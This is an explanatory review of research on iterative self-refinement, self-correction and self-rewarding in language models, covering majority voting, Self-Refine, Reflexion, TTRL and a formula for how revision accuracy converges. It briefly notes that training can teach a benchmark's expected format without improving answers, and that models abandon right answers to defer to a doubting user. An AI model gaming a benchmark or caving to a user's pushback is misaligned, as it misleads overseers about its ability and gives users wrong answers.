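# Limits of iterative self-refinement and self-rewarding in language models

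## What are self-refinement and self-rewarding, and what are they hoped to achieve?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training. Self-refinement and self-rewarding both use a model's own judgment to get better results from it. In self-refinement, the model answers a question, criticises the answer and rewrites it, while the weights stay the same. In self-rewarding, the model produces answers, grades them and trains on its own grades, which changes the weights. The hope is that both methods could let a model improve without people supplying the right answers. Interest has grown quickly. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that 74% appeared in 2026, though its search favoured recent work.

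### Many answers from one model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. For any question, this gives a probability distribution over answers, and software draws one answer from it. Asking the same question 200 times can produce 200 different texts, with several different final answers among them. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. Always choosing the most likely next word, known as greedy decoding, removes the variation.

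Suppose a model gets a problem right in 50 of 200 samples. Its pass@1, the chance that a single sample is right, is 0.25. The more general measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k samples is right, averaged over a set of problems. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimated it for each problem from n samples, of which c are right:

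pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items out of a, so the fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the n are all wrong. With n = 200, c = 50 and k = 10, pass@10 is about 0.95, so a model that fails three times out of four nearly always has a right answer in a batch of ten. But pass@k counts the batch as a success even if nobody can tell which answer is right.

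One way to choose is majority voting, which takes the final answer that comes up most often. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced it for models that write out their reasoning. The intuition is that different sound arguments lead to the same answer, while mistakes lead to many different ones. In the example above, if no wrong answer turns up more than 20 times in the 200 samples, the vote picks the right one even though the model is usually wrong. With 40 samples per question, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, without any new information from outside the model.

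But if 80 of the 150 wrong samples share the same mistake, the vote picks that mistake, and drawing more samples only makes this outcome more certain. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this risk, particularly on complex reasoning tasks, and *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting hurts small models on most hard science problems. Voting also requires answers that a program can match against each other, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it is unclear how to apply it to essays.

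### Produce, judge, then revise or retrain

Most of the training methods run the same loop, which *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) breaks into three steps. The model generates several answers, judges them itself, and is then trained to favour the answers that scored well. Self-refinement keeps the first two steps but replaces the training with a rewrite of the answer.

The training loop can improve a model only if its answers differ in quality, since a model that gives the same answer every time leaves nothing to choose between. The judgments must also correlate with real quality, at least on average, and the update must carry the quality of the chosen answers over into the new model. This last condition is easy to misjudge because, as Song and colleagues point out, training may simply teach a model the output format that a benchmark expects, which raises the score without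 improving the underlying answers.

Rewriting an answer helps only with the current question because it leaves the model unchanged. Training on the model's own judgments changes its weights, so the effects carry over to every later answer, including the effects of any errors in those judgments.

These methods also differ in where the judgment comes from. It can come from the model itself, as a written critique, a mark out of five, the probability the model gave to its own answer, or the agreement among its samples. It can also come from an external verifier, a check that does not depend on the model, such as a proof checker, a test suite or a reference answer. Chen and colleagues made an early comparison using Codex-S, a 2021 model for writing code, on 164 programming problems. One sample per problem solved 37.7% of them. Drawing 100 samples and keeping the one to which the model gave the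 highest average probability solved 44.5%. Keeping a sample that passed the problem's unit tests (small programs that check the output) solved 77.5%.

Those same tests defined success, so 77.5% is the ceiling for any way of choosing among the 100 samples. Choosing by the model's own probabilities achieved about a sixth of the available gain. Average probability is a crude measure, and a model asked to inspect its code might do better. Still, the ordering seems to hold widely. Chen, Wang and Qu rank sources of judgment from proof checkers, through program runs and trained judges, down to a model's own confidence. They find stronger demonstrated self-improvement with higher-ranked sources, but call this a qualitative pattern in the papers, not a measured law.

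*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) uses "self-improvement" for any repeated loop that runs without continuing human annotation, even if a verifier or a stronger teacher model does the judging. Under that definition, a system can "self-improve" on information that comes entirely from outside it, so the word "self" in a method's name doesn't show where its information comes from.

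Reinforcement learning is a common way to turn judgments into new weights. The model samples an answer to a prompt, and the answer receives a numerical score called the reward. Over many prompts, the training algorithm raises the expected reward by adjusting the weights to make high-reward answers more likely. A penalty often keeps the new model close to the old one. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal update multiplies the old probability of each answer by exp(reward/β) and rescales the total to one. In the running example, with a reward of 1 for the right answer, 0 for anything else and β = 1, the probability of the right answer rises from 0.25 to about 0.48. The update would favour a wrong answer just as strongly if that answer received the reward instead. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model trained on people's choices between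 answers assigns the reward. Direct preference optimisation, a closely related method, trains directly on pairs of a better and a worse answer, without a reward model.

### From self-generated reasoning to rewards without labels

The current line of work starts with *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which trained a model on its own written reasoning, keeping only the reasoning whose final answer matched the answer key.

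Later that year Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, trained a model without reference answers. They sampled 32 solutions to each training question from PaLM-540B, treated the majority answer as correct, and trained on the solutions that reached it. One of their examples is a restaurant bill with a $10 appetizer, four $20 entrees and a 20% tip. Two samples reached $108, while a third left out the appetizer and got $96. The two that agreed went into the training data. An answer treated as correct without confirmation from outside the model is called a pseudo-label. On GSM8K, accuracy with majority voting rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. It helped that agreement was correlated with correctness on these questions. Wrong answers that won the vote usually did so by a thin majority, so they contributed few solutions to the training set. This correlation was found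 for PaLM-540B on grade-school arithmetic and is not guaranteed to hold on harder material.

In 2023 researchers turned to revision without training. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses three prompts to have a single model write a draft, give specific and actionable feedback on it, and rewrite it. The earlier drafts and feedback stay in the prompt, and the cycle repeats up to four times, ending early if the feedback signals a stop. When asked for code that sums the numbers from 1 to N, the model wrote a loop, criticised it as slow, and then replaced it with the formula N(N+1)/2. The results varied widely by task. With GPT-4, the preference score for dialogue responses rose from 25.4 to 74.6, while accuracy on mathematics rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%.

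*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added a memory. After a failed attempt, the model writes a note on what went wrong and sees it on the next attempt, again with no change to the weights. The way failure was detected varied by experiment. For question answering, the model's answer was compared with the reference answer, which is the strongest kind of outside information. For programming, an interpreter ran unit tests that the model had written itself, so only the execution was external. The method solved 91% of the problems on HumanEval, the set also used to test Codex-S, against 80% for GPT-4 alone. Self-criticism should not get all the credit for that result, because running the tests also gave the model external feedback.

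Self-rewarding proper began with *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), in which Llama 2 70B graded its own answers and was trained on the resulting preferences in successive rounds. In 2025, researchers began using majority votes as a reward for reinforcement learning. In *TTRL*, Zuo and colleagues (2025) sampled answers to unlabeled test questions and gave a reward of 1 to every sample that matched the majority answer and 0 to the rest. The trained model could surpass the majority-vote accuracy of the model it started from, which might have seemed the upper limit. But training can also reinforce a shared mistake like the one in the voting example. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer receives the reward and gains a larger share of the vote with each round.

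### The bootstrapping hope

One motive is the cost of expert-written training data, and Yang and colleagues also see its supply falling behind what larger models need. They worry too that human feedback may limit how far models can improve, because people can give little useful guidance on work beyond their own ability. Yuan and colleagues similarly start from the premise that superhuman agents will need superhuman feedback. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises the more everyday concern that new or specialised fields may have neither labelled answers nor reliable verifiers.

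The hope rests on the fact that checking an answer can be easier than finding one. Finding the two factors of 8,051 takes a search, while checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. If language models are similarly better at judging answers than at producing them, their judgments contain information that their first answers don't use. Say a model answers 60% of questions correctly at the first attempt, but reaches 70% when it picks among several of its own answers. Training on its picks could produce a second model that gets 70% at the first attempt.

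If the model's judgment did not improve, the loop would stop producing gains at about that point, because the second model would already answer as well as the old judgments could select. To go further, training must also make the model a better judge, so that the second model's picks reach, say, 76% and a third model can learn from them. The full hope of bootstrapping therefore requires that the model judge better than it produces, that training transfer this advantage to its answers, and that the same training improve its judgment enough to open a new advantage.

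Yuan and colleagues expected that progress in answering might carry over to grading, and vice versa, because the same weights do both and grading an answer is itself a matter of following instructions. A separate, frozen reward model cannot improve in this way. Both abilities did improve over the rounds in their experiments, but the researchers expected that in real-world settings the effect "likely saturates", meaning that further rounds would bring little or no improvement.

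If a model can correct its answer, Huang, Chen and colleagues ask in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), "why doesn't it simply offer the correct answer in its initial attempt?" They studied intrinsic self-correction, which is self-refinement with no outside information about whether the answer is right. The second attempt uses the same weights and the same question. If the first prompt was good, they argue, the first answer should already be about the best the model will give to it, and asking for a review only adds text to the prompt, which may pull the model away from a right answer. In their tests on reasoning problems, accuracy mostly fell after self-correction.

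A model's first answer is a single sample and may not be the best it can produce. A model that is right in 50 of 200 samples can produce the right answer but usually gives a wrong one, and majority voting can improve its results without outside help. A finished draft can also reveal problems that were not visible when the first line was written, such as a total that contradicts an earlier step. Some revisions don't correct an error. The loop that summed the numbers from 1 to N already worked, and a first prompt that asked for fast code might have produced the formula immediately.

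For a question with one right answer, revision helps only if the model can tell its right drafts from its wrong ones when it critiques them. On the mathematics problems in Madaan and colleagues' experiments, ChatGPT's first answers were wrong about a quarter of the time, but in 94% of cases its feedback was that everything looked good.

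## Can a model correct its reasoning when it is simply asked to?

In 2023, language models mostly could not correct their reasoning when simply asked to. Huang and colleagues tested intrinsic self-correction with three prompts. The first asks the model a question, the second asks it to review its answer and write feedback, and the third asks it to answer the question again given that feedback. One round takes three calls to the model, and two rounds take five.

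Their main question sets were GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 on 1,319 GSM8K questions and 1,221 CommonSenseQA questions. To save money, they tested GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 70B on 200 randomly chosen questions from each set.

Earlier papers had reported large gains from loops like this one, but Huang and colleagues could reproduce them only by using oracle labels, as those papers had. An oracle label is a known correct answer used to decide whether to revise or when to stop. With oracle labels, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, while GPT-4 rose from 95.5% to 97.5% on GSM8K. Accuracy cannot fall in this setup, because the model revises only answers that are already wrong. The setup also has little practical use, because it requires knowing the correct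 answers in advance.

Without the key, the model has to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Model | Questions | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
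| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

Scores in every row are lower after review than before, but some of the losses are stronger evidence than others. Llama 2's are far too large to be chance. GPT-4-Turbo's amount to a handful of questions out of 200 and depend on the wording of the review prompt. When the prompt was "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation", GPT-4-Turbo finished half a point below its first answers on both sets, a difference of one question each. For the stronger models, then, the review prompts ranged from harmful to useless.

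On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time. When it changed its answer, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. In one problem, a host was buying $2 gift bags for a party with 16 invited guests, and planned on 0.75 bags per guest because a quarter of them wouldn't come. The model first subtracted the absent quarter twice and got $18, but on review it found the error and corrected the answer to $24. In another problem, it correctly calculated that 30 days of yogurt would cost $75, but on review it wrongly said that the calculation contained a mistake.

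A little arithmetic shows how easily such a trade goes wrong. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, s the share of right answers that revision spoils, and f the share of wrong answers that it fixes. After one round, accuracy is

a(1 − s) + (1 − a)f

so revision helps only if f/s is greater than a/(1 − a). A model that starts at 50% needs only to fix wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoils right ones. A model that starts at 95.5%, as GPT-4 did on GSM8K, must fix them at more than 21 times the rate.

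A model can therefore have some sense of which answers are wrong and still become less accurate when it revises. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) challenged ten models on their answers to classification questions. All ten changed a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones, but its accuracy fell by 6.4 points because it had far more right answers to begin with. Across all models, 46% of answers changed and accuracy fell by 17 points. Part of this drop comes from deference to the user, since accuracy fell by 22.9 points after "I don't think so, are you sure?" but by only 7.2 after the more neutral "Are you absolutely certain about that?"

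### Unequal budgets and weak first prompts

Oracle labels were only one of the problems that Huang and colleagues saw in earlier work. Another was that researchers compared methods that used different numbers of answers. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model read and criticise one another's answers before answering again. The original evaluation set three debating copies against a majority vote among three answers, although the debate generates more answers than that. Huang and colleagues reran it on GSM8K with GPT-3.5 and counted every response:

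| Responses used | Debate | Majority voting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

Debate between copies of the model and majority voting over separate answers both beat a single answer, which scored 76.7%. With equal compute, however, debate scored lower than voting.

The remaining problem was the first prompt, which mostly affects Self-Refine. Madaan and colleagues found almost no gain on mathematics but large gains on tasks of style and coverage. With GPT-4, scores rose from 3.8 to 36.2 for reversing the sentiment of a text, from 27.4 to 56.2 for code readability, and from 15 to 45 for constrained generation, which asks for text containing 20 to 30 given concepts. In tasks like these, a user could state the requirement in the first prompt.

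Huang and colleagues tested this on constrained generation. The original first prompt didn't clearly state that the text had to include all the concepts, but the feedback prompt included an instruction to look for missing ones. With these prompts, GPT-3.5's coverage rose from 53.0% to 61.1% over seven calls. When the researchers told the model at the start to include all the concepts, its first draft reached 81.8%, and revision lowered coverage to 75.1%. The gain in the original setup therefore came mainly from an instruction that could have been given in the first prompt, without the extra calls.

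Madaan and colleagues have evidence that the content of the feedback matters. On sentiment reversal, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. However, a prompt that elicits specific feedback also tells the model more about what the task requires, so this comparison can't fully separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of that extra information. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) runs Self-Refine with generic feedback prompts, on the grounds that task-specific ones can artificially inflate the method's results.

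Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed this literature in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* They separated the question of whether a model can correct itself using only its own abilities from the question of whether outside information can improve the best first answers it can give. A careless first prompt can make the answer to either question appear to be yes. The survey also lists several studies in which models failed even to detect their own mistakes, at least under certain conditions, which raises the question of which step of the loop fails.

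### Finding an error and fixing it

To correct itself, a model must notice that something is wrong and then produce something better. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested these two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words or tracking objects as people swap them, and labelled the first logical error in each. In one, the model leaves out "hypochlorite" at the fourth step of sorting four words. People labelled the errors for four of the five kinds of puzzle, and they agreed almost perfectly despite having no special expertise.

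The models did much worse. GPT-4, the best of five, named the exact step, or correctly reported that there was no error, in 52.87% of cases when checking another model's work. PaLM 2, checking its own solutions, managed 24.65% at best. Asking for a more thorough check didn't solve the problem, because the more separate judgments a model made about a solution, the more often it reported errors in solutions that had none.

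To test whether PaLM 2 could correct its mistakes, the researchers told it where the first error was. The model kept the steps before the error, sampled a different version of the faulty step, and continued from there. This repaired between 18% and 44% of wrong answers, depending on the puzzle, compared with 5% to 22% when the researchers picked the location at random. Knowing the location therefore helps a lot, but the paper's title slightly overstates the result, since most wrong answers stayed wrong even with this help.

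The repairs also spoiled some right answers, because a solution can contain a faulty step and still reach the right answer. On the object-tracking puzzle, the method fixed 43.9% of wrong answers and spoiled 6.7% of right ones. Tyen and colleagues point out that a model starting at 50% accuracy would then rise to 68.6%, while one starting at 99% would fall to 92.8%. They also simulated error-finders of varying quality. For most puzzles, the method fixed a larger share of wrong answers than it spoiled of right ones once the error-finder was correct 60% to 70% of the time. GPT-4 was less accurate than that at finding errors.

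Graph colouring shows the same weakness more clearly. The task is to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour, and a solution can be checked by looking at each link. Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, gave GPT-4 100 such problems. It solved 16 at the first attempt, but only one after up to 15 rounds of criticising its own answers. It produced a correct colouring at some point in 40 runs but never recognised one as correct. In 39 of those runs, it rejected the colouring by wrongly claiming that linked points shared a colour. The other correct colouring became the final answer only because there were no rounds left.

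Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, extended the experiment to three more puzzles. The Game of 24 asks for an arithmetic expression that makes 24 from four numbers. Blocksworld asks for a sequence of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with the names disguised. They chose puzzles with many possible answers because on a multiple-choice question even a simple program succeeds eventually if it never repeats a rejected option. The outside checker in this table told GPT-4 only that an answer was wrong:

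| Puzzle | First answer | Self-criticism | Majority of 15 | Outside checker | Right answers that GPT-4 rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 6% | 36% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 14% | 38% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 42% | 60% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 4% | 10% | 97.1% |

GPT-4 could produce many more right answers than it kept. Its rejection of right answers, shown in the last column, largely explains the losses. The two puzzles on which it rejected nearly every right answer are also the ones on which self-criticism eliminated nearly all of its successes.

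Blocksworld, a planning puzzle, is an exception that the 2023 debate tended to overlook. GPT-4 rejected fewer right answers there than on the other puzzles, and self-criticism without outside help raised its score by 15 points, well above the score from a majority vote among 15 samples. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because each puzzle had only 100 problems.

### The same error in someone else's message

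A model may miss an error because it lacks the knowledge to see it, or because it has the knowledge but doesn't apply it to its own text. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by planting the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. A model corrected a user who claimed that 1 + 1 is 3, but when its own reply began with the same claim, it stopped without correcting it.

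Tsui measures the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 20% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 75%, which is the relative drop in its recovery rate. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that had not been trained to reason at length. The errors ranged from trivial slips to faulty steps in long mathematical solutions.

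Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. DeepSeek-V3's average accuracy, for instance, rose from 56.7% to 90.2%. "Wait" does not identify the error, so the models must already have had much of the knowledge they needed to correct it. Tsui traces the failure to training data, in which example replies almost never contain a mistake followed by a correction. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples with many such corrections cut its blind spot by 76.0%. Models trained to reason at length, whose training data also contains many corrections, showed little or no blind spot.

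This is evidence against the claim that models can't judge their own reasoning, but it is weaker than the headline figure suggests. Tsui planted the errors, and many of them were easier to spot than the ones a model makes itself. When he put errors that models had actually made into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Every answer in the main test was wrong, so doubting an answer could not lower a model's accuracy. In ordinary use, "Wait" would also follow right answers, and Laban and colleagues' results show how much accuracy models can lose by doubting those.

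### Newer models and checkable problems

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (June 2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, repeated the basic experiment with five newer models and chose tasks on which they thought a second look might help. The clearest was Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT problem is a list of conditions such as "x1 is true or x5 is false", and the solver must set every variable so that all the conditions hold. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one means going down the list. The other reasoning tasks came from BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning puzzles, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam), a set of expert-level academic questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after revision:

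| Model | SAT | BBEH, open answers | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE, multiple choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 17.0 → 25.7 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
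| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 80.9 → 82.3 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

The Gemini Pro row shows results for 3 Pro on SAT and BBEH and for 2.5 Pro on HLE. On the two multiple-choice sets, only DeepSeek and Flash Lite had statistically significant gains.

The SAT gains are large and look like real correction. DeepSeek fixed about two thirds of its wrong answers and made only one right answer wrong out of 234 problems. Across the five models, revision turned a right answer into a wrong one on at most 2.1% of the problems. In 2023, by contrast, GPT-4 accepted only 2 of 100 correct graph colourings, although solutions to both colouring and SAT problems are easy to check. The puzzles and prompts differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison over time, but the most likely explanation seems to be that models have become better at carrying out simple checks.

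On HLE, by contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5 first answered 22 of 200 questions correctly. After revision it had only 5 of those right, but it had corrected 22 others, for a total of 27. A model that abandons three quarters of its right answers can't tell them from its wrong ones. Its score rose because it had few right answers to lose, as the formula above predicts. If it had started at 80% accuracy and kept right answers and corrected wrong ones at the same rates, it would have fallen to about 21%.

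To find out when revision helps, Stav and colleagues had two other models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, rate the 23 kinds of puzzle in BBEH by how easy it is to check an answer. These ratings had a correlation of 0.65 with the average gain from revision, where 1 would mean that the two rankings match exactly. Ratings of how much reasoning a puzzle needs had a correlation of 0.54 with the gain. Movie recommendation, which scored low on both, lost 4.3 points. Some puzzles didn't fit the pattern, however. Logic-grid puzzles gained the most, 16.2 points, despite a checkability score of only 36 out of 100, while the most checkable puzzle, which involves matching brackets, gained 3.1.

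These results rule out the broad version of the 2023 claim. Models can improve their answers to some reasoning problems without outside feedback, most clearly when they can check a finished draft condition by condition, as in SAT. The diagnosis behind the claim has held up much better. When a model can't tell right answers from wrong ones, revision spoils some right answers while fixing some wrong ones, and the result depends mostly on how many were right to begin with.

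Huang and colleagues' objections to weak experiments still apply, including to this one. For the open-answer BBEH puzzles, the first prompt told the model to act as a "precise short-answer engine", while the revision prompt allowed it to think step by step. Some of the gain may therefore come from reasoning that a better first prompt would have produced. Stav and colleagues did check that the revision prompts added no new facts about the task, and the first HLE prompt already asked for detailed reasoning. On SAT, the revision prompt explained how to check each condition and presented the draft as a "proposed solution", without saying who wrote it. Given Tsui's findings, that framing may also have helped, but nobody has tested this here.

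More importantly, Stav and colleagues compared revision, which takes two or three calls to the model, with a single answer, and did not test majority voting or any other use of the same number of calls. This omission matters less on SAT, where many different solutions can be correct and a vote among them means little. On BBEH and HLE, the answers are easy to match, and voting beat debate at equal compute in 2023. Without that comparison, the gains on those two sets show that a second attempt helps, but not that self-criticism is the best way to use it.

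## Why does repeated revision level off?

A round of revision fixes some wrong answers and spoils some right ones. As accuracy rises, there are fewer wrong answers left to fix and more right ones to spoil, so the gains shrink and the losses grow until they cancel out. Individual answers may keep changing after that, but accuracy stays about the same.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, measured the two sides of this trade separately. Their confidence level, CL, is the chance that a right answer is still right after revision. Their critique score, CS, is the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. In the earlier formula for a single round, CL is 1 − s and CS is f. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, then used the two numbers to predict accuracy after any number of rounds. If both chances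 stay constant, accuracy after round t is

Acc(t) = CL · Acc(t−1) + CS · (1 − Acc(t−1))

Accuracy stops changing at a limit L, where the model spoils as many answers as it fixes: L(1 − CL) = (1 − L)CS. Solving for L gives

L = CS / (1 − CL + CS)

Subtracting L from both sides of the first equation shows how accuracy approaches this limit:

Acc(t) − L = (CL − CS) · (Acc(t−1) − L)

Each round therefore multiplies the distance between the model's accuracy and its limit by CL − CS. With CL = 0.9 and CS = 0.4, the limit is 80% and the distance halves every round. A model that starts at 60% rises to 70%, 75% and 77.5%, while one that starts at 100% falls to 90%, 85% and 82.5%.

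The accuracy of a model's first answers doesn't affect its limit. Yang and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 8B by choosing its first answers so that 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of them were correct. Accuracy converged to the same value each time, which meant that it fell when all the first answers were correct.

The limit on accuracy depends only on the ratio between the rate at which the model fixes wrong answers and the rate at which it spoils right ones, while the speed of approach depends on the sum of the two rates. A model that fixes 40% of wrong answers and spoils 20% of right ones in each round has a limit of 67%, and so does a model that fixes 2% and spoils 1%. The first closes 60% of the remaining gap to the limit in each round, and the second closes only 3%. A score that barely changes between rounds may therefore still be far from its limit.

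### One model on two kinds of problem

The rates for DeepSeek V3.1 come from the SAT and HLE experiments by Stav and colleagues, who ran only one round. The later rounds and the limits in this table are extrapolations from the formula.

| | SAT | HLE, multiple choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers that stayed right | 183 of 184 (CL ≈ 0.995) | 10 of 27 (CL ≈ 0.37) |
| Wrong answers that became right | 34 of 50 (CS = 0.68) | 30 of 173 (CS ≈ 0.17) |
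| First answers | 78.6% | 13.5% |
| After one round | 92.7% | 20.0% |
| After two rounds (extrapolated) | 97.2% | 21.3% |
| After three rounds (extrapolated) | 98.6% | 21.5% |
| Limit (extrapolated) | 99.2% | 21.6% |

On SAT, the model almost never changes a right answer to a wrong one, so accuracy can keep rising until few wrong answers are left. The exact limit is uncertain because it depends on a single such change. With three, the limit would be 97.7%.

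On HLE, the first round of revision achieves most of the possible gain because the model keeps so little of its first attempt. If it ignored its draft and answered again, its chance of answering a given question correctly would be the same after a right draft (CL) as after a wrong one (CS), and accuracy would reach its limit in one round. The measured gap between CL and CS is 0.20, which is fairly close to zero.

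### When revision lowers accuracy

Revision lowers accuracy when a model starts above its limit. As long as CL is greater than CS, accuracy moves steadily towards the limit and never crosses it, so a loop that loses accuracy in its first round will not recover in later ones.

Repeated revision moves a model's accuracy toward a limit, so it can help a weaker model that starts below its limit and hurt a stronger one that starts above. In Yang and colleagues' 2024 measurements on GSM8K, Llama 3 8B rose from 71.0% to 78.1% after one round, while GPT-4 Turbo fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. The measurements imply limits of about 84% for Llama 3 8B and 88% for GPT-4 Turbo.

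*MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials-science questions, shows the same effect within one dataset. Across five models not trained to reason at length, revision worsened 342 answers and improved 233. The loss was 2.6% on easy questions, 1.8% on medium ones and 1.1% on hard ones, where the models had fewer right answers to lose. In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had wrongly identified a problem in it.

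The wording of the prompt also changes the limit. Yang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 8B revise its GSM8K answers, first by asking it the question again and then with a prompt that began "Are you sure?" The second prompt raised CS from 44.9% to 47.9% but cut CL from 91.7% to 77.7%. This lowers the implied limit from 84% to 68%, which is below the model's starting accuracy. A prompt that told the model its answer was likely to be correct had the opposite effect, raising CL to 93.5% and lowering CS to 32.9%.

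Losses are common in newer tests too. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 open models and found that revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a set of cause-and-effect questions. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gain on GSM8K, 25.5 points, but it started at only 17.4%. Its predecessor scored 71.0% in Yang and colleagues' tests, so the prompt or a limit on answer length probably lowered the 3.1 model's first score.

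One remedy is to revise only the answers that are likely to benefit. Zhang trained a small classifier to select them using features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. But for Qwen3-Coder-30B on the cause-and-effect questions, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, and using the classifier eliminated the entire gain. Zhang calls these results exploratory. Training the classifier also requires known answers, so deciding when to revise depends on outside information even though the revision itself does not.

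### Why oracle labels look so good

With oracle labels, the model never revises a right answer, so CL is 1 and the formula becomes

Acc(t) = 1 − (1 − CS)^t · (1 − Acc(0))

This tends to 100% for any CS above zero, however small. If DeepSeek V3.1 had oracle labels on HLE and kept its CS of 0.17, the formula predicts 67% after five rounds and 87% after ten. Without the labels, its predicted limit is 22%. The difference comes entirely from the labels, which keep the model from losing any right answer it reaches but don't make it better at fixing errors.

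If each revision is no better than a fresh attempt, CS equals the starting accuracy p, and the formula gives 1 − (1 − p)^(t+1), which is pass@k with k = t + 1 for a problem with success rate p. An experiment with oracle labels can therefore show large gains even when the model is only guessing again. This is why the early gains shrank or reversed when Huang and colleagues removed the labels.

### How well the formula fits

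To test the theory, Yang and colleagues (2025) estimated CL and CS from a single round and compared the predicted curve with measured accuracy over five rounds. They used eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and several open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and eight datasets covering mathematics, code, instruction following and general knowledge. Because testing all 64 combinations would have been too expensive, they ran only some, including all eight models on BoolQ and GLM4-9B on all eight datasets. The predicted and measured curves are close in the plots, but the paper gives no overall figure for the error.

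Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkovScale*, derived the same limit and ran the loop for much longer. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, scored 87.0% on GSM8K at first, 88.4% with up to 8 rounds and 88.2% with up to 64. Across five mathematics sets, its final accuracy differed from the calculated limit by 2.88 points on average. This agreement may be less impressive than it sounds, because Wang and colleagues define the limit from the rates observed while running the loop on the dataset. Once a run has levelled off, its fixes and losses balance by definition, so rates counted over that run will reproduce its accuracy almost automatically. Yang and colleagues set a harder test by predicting five rounds from one.

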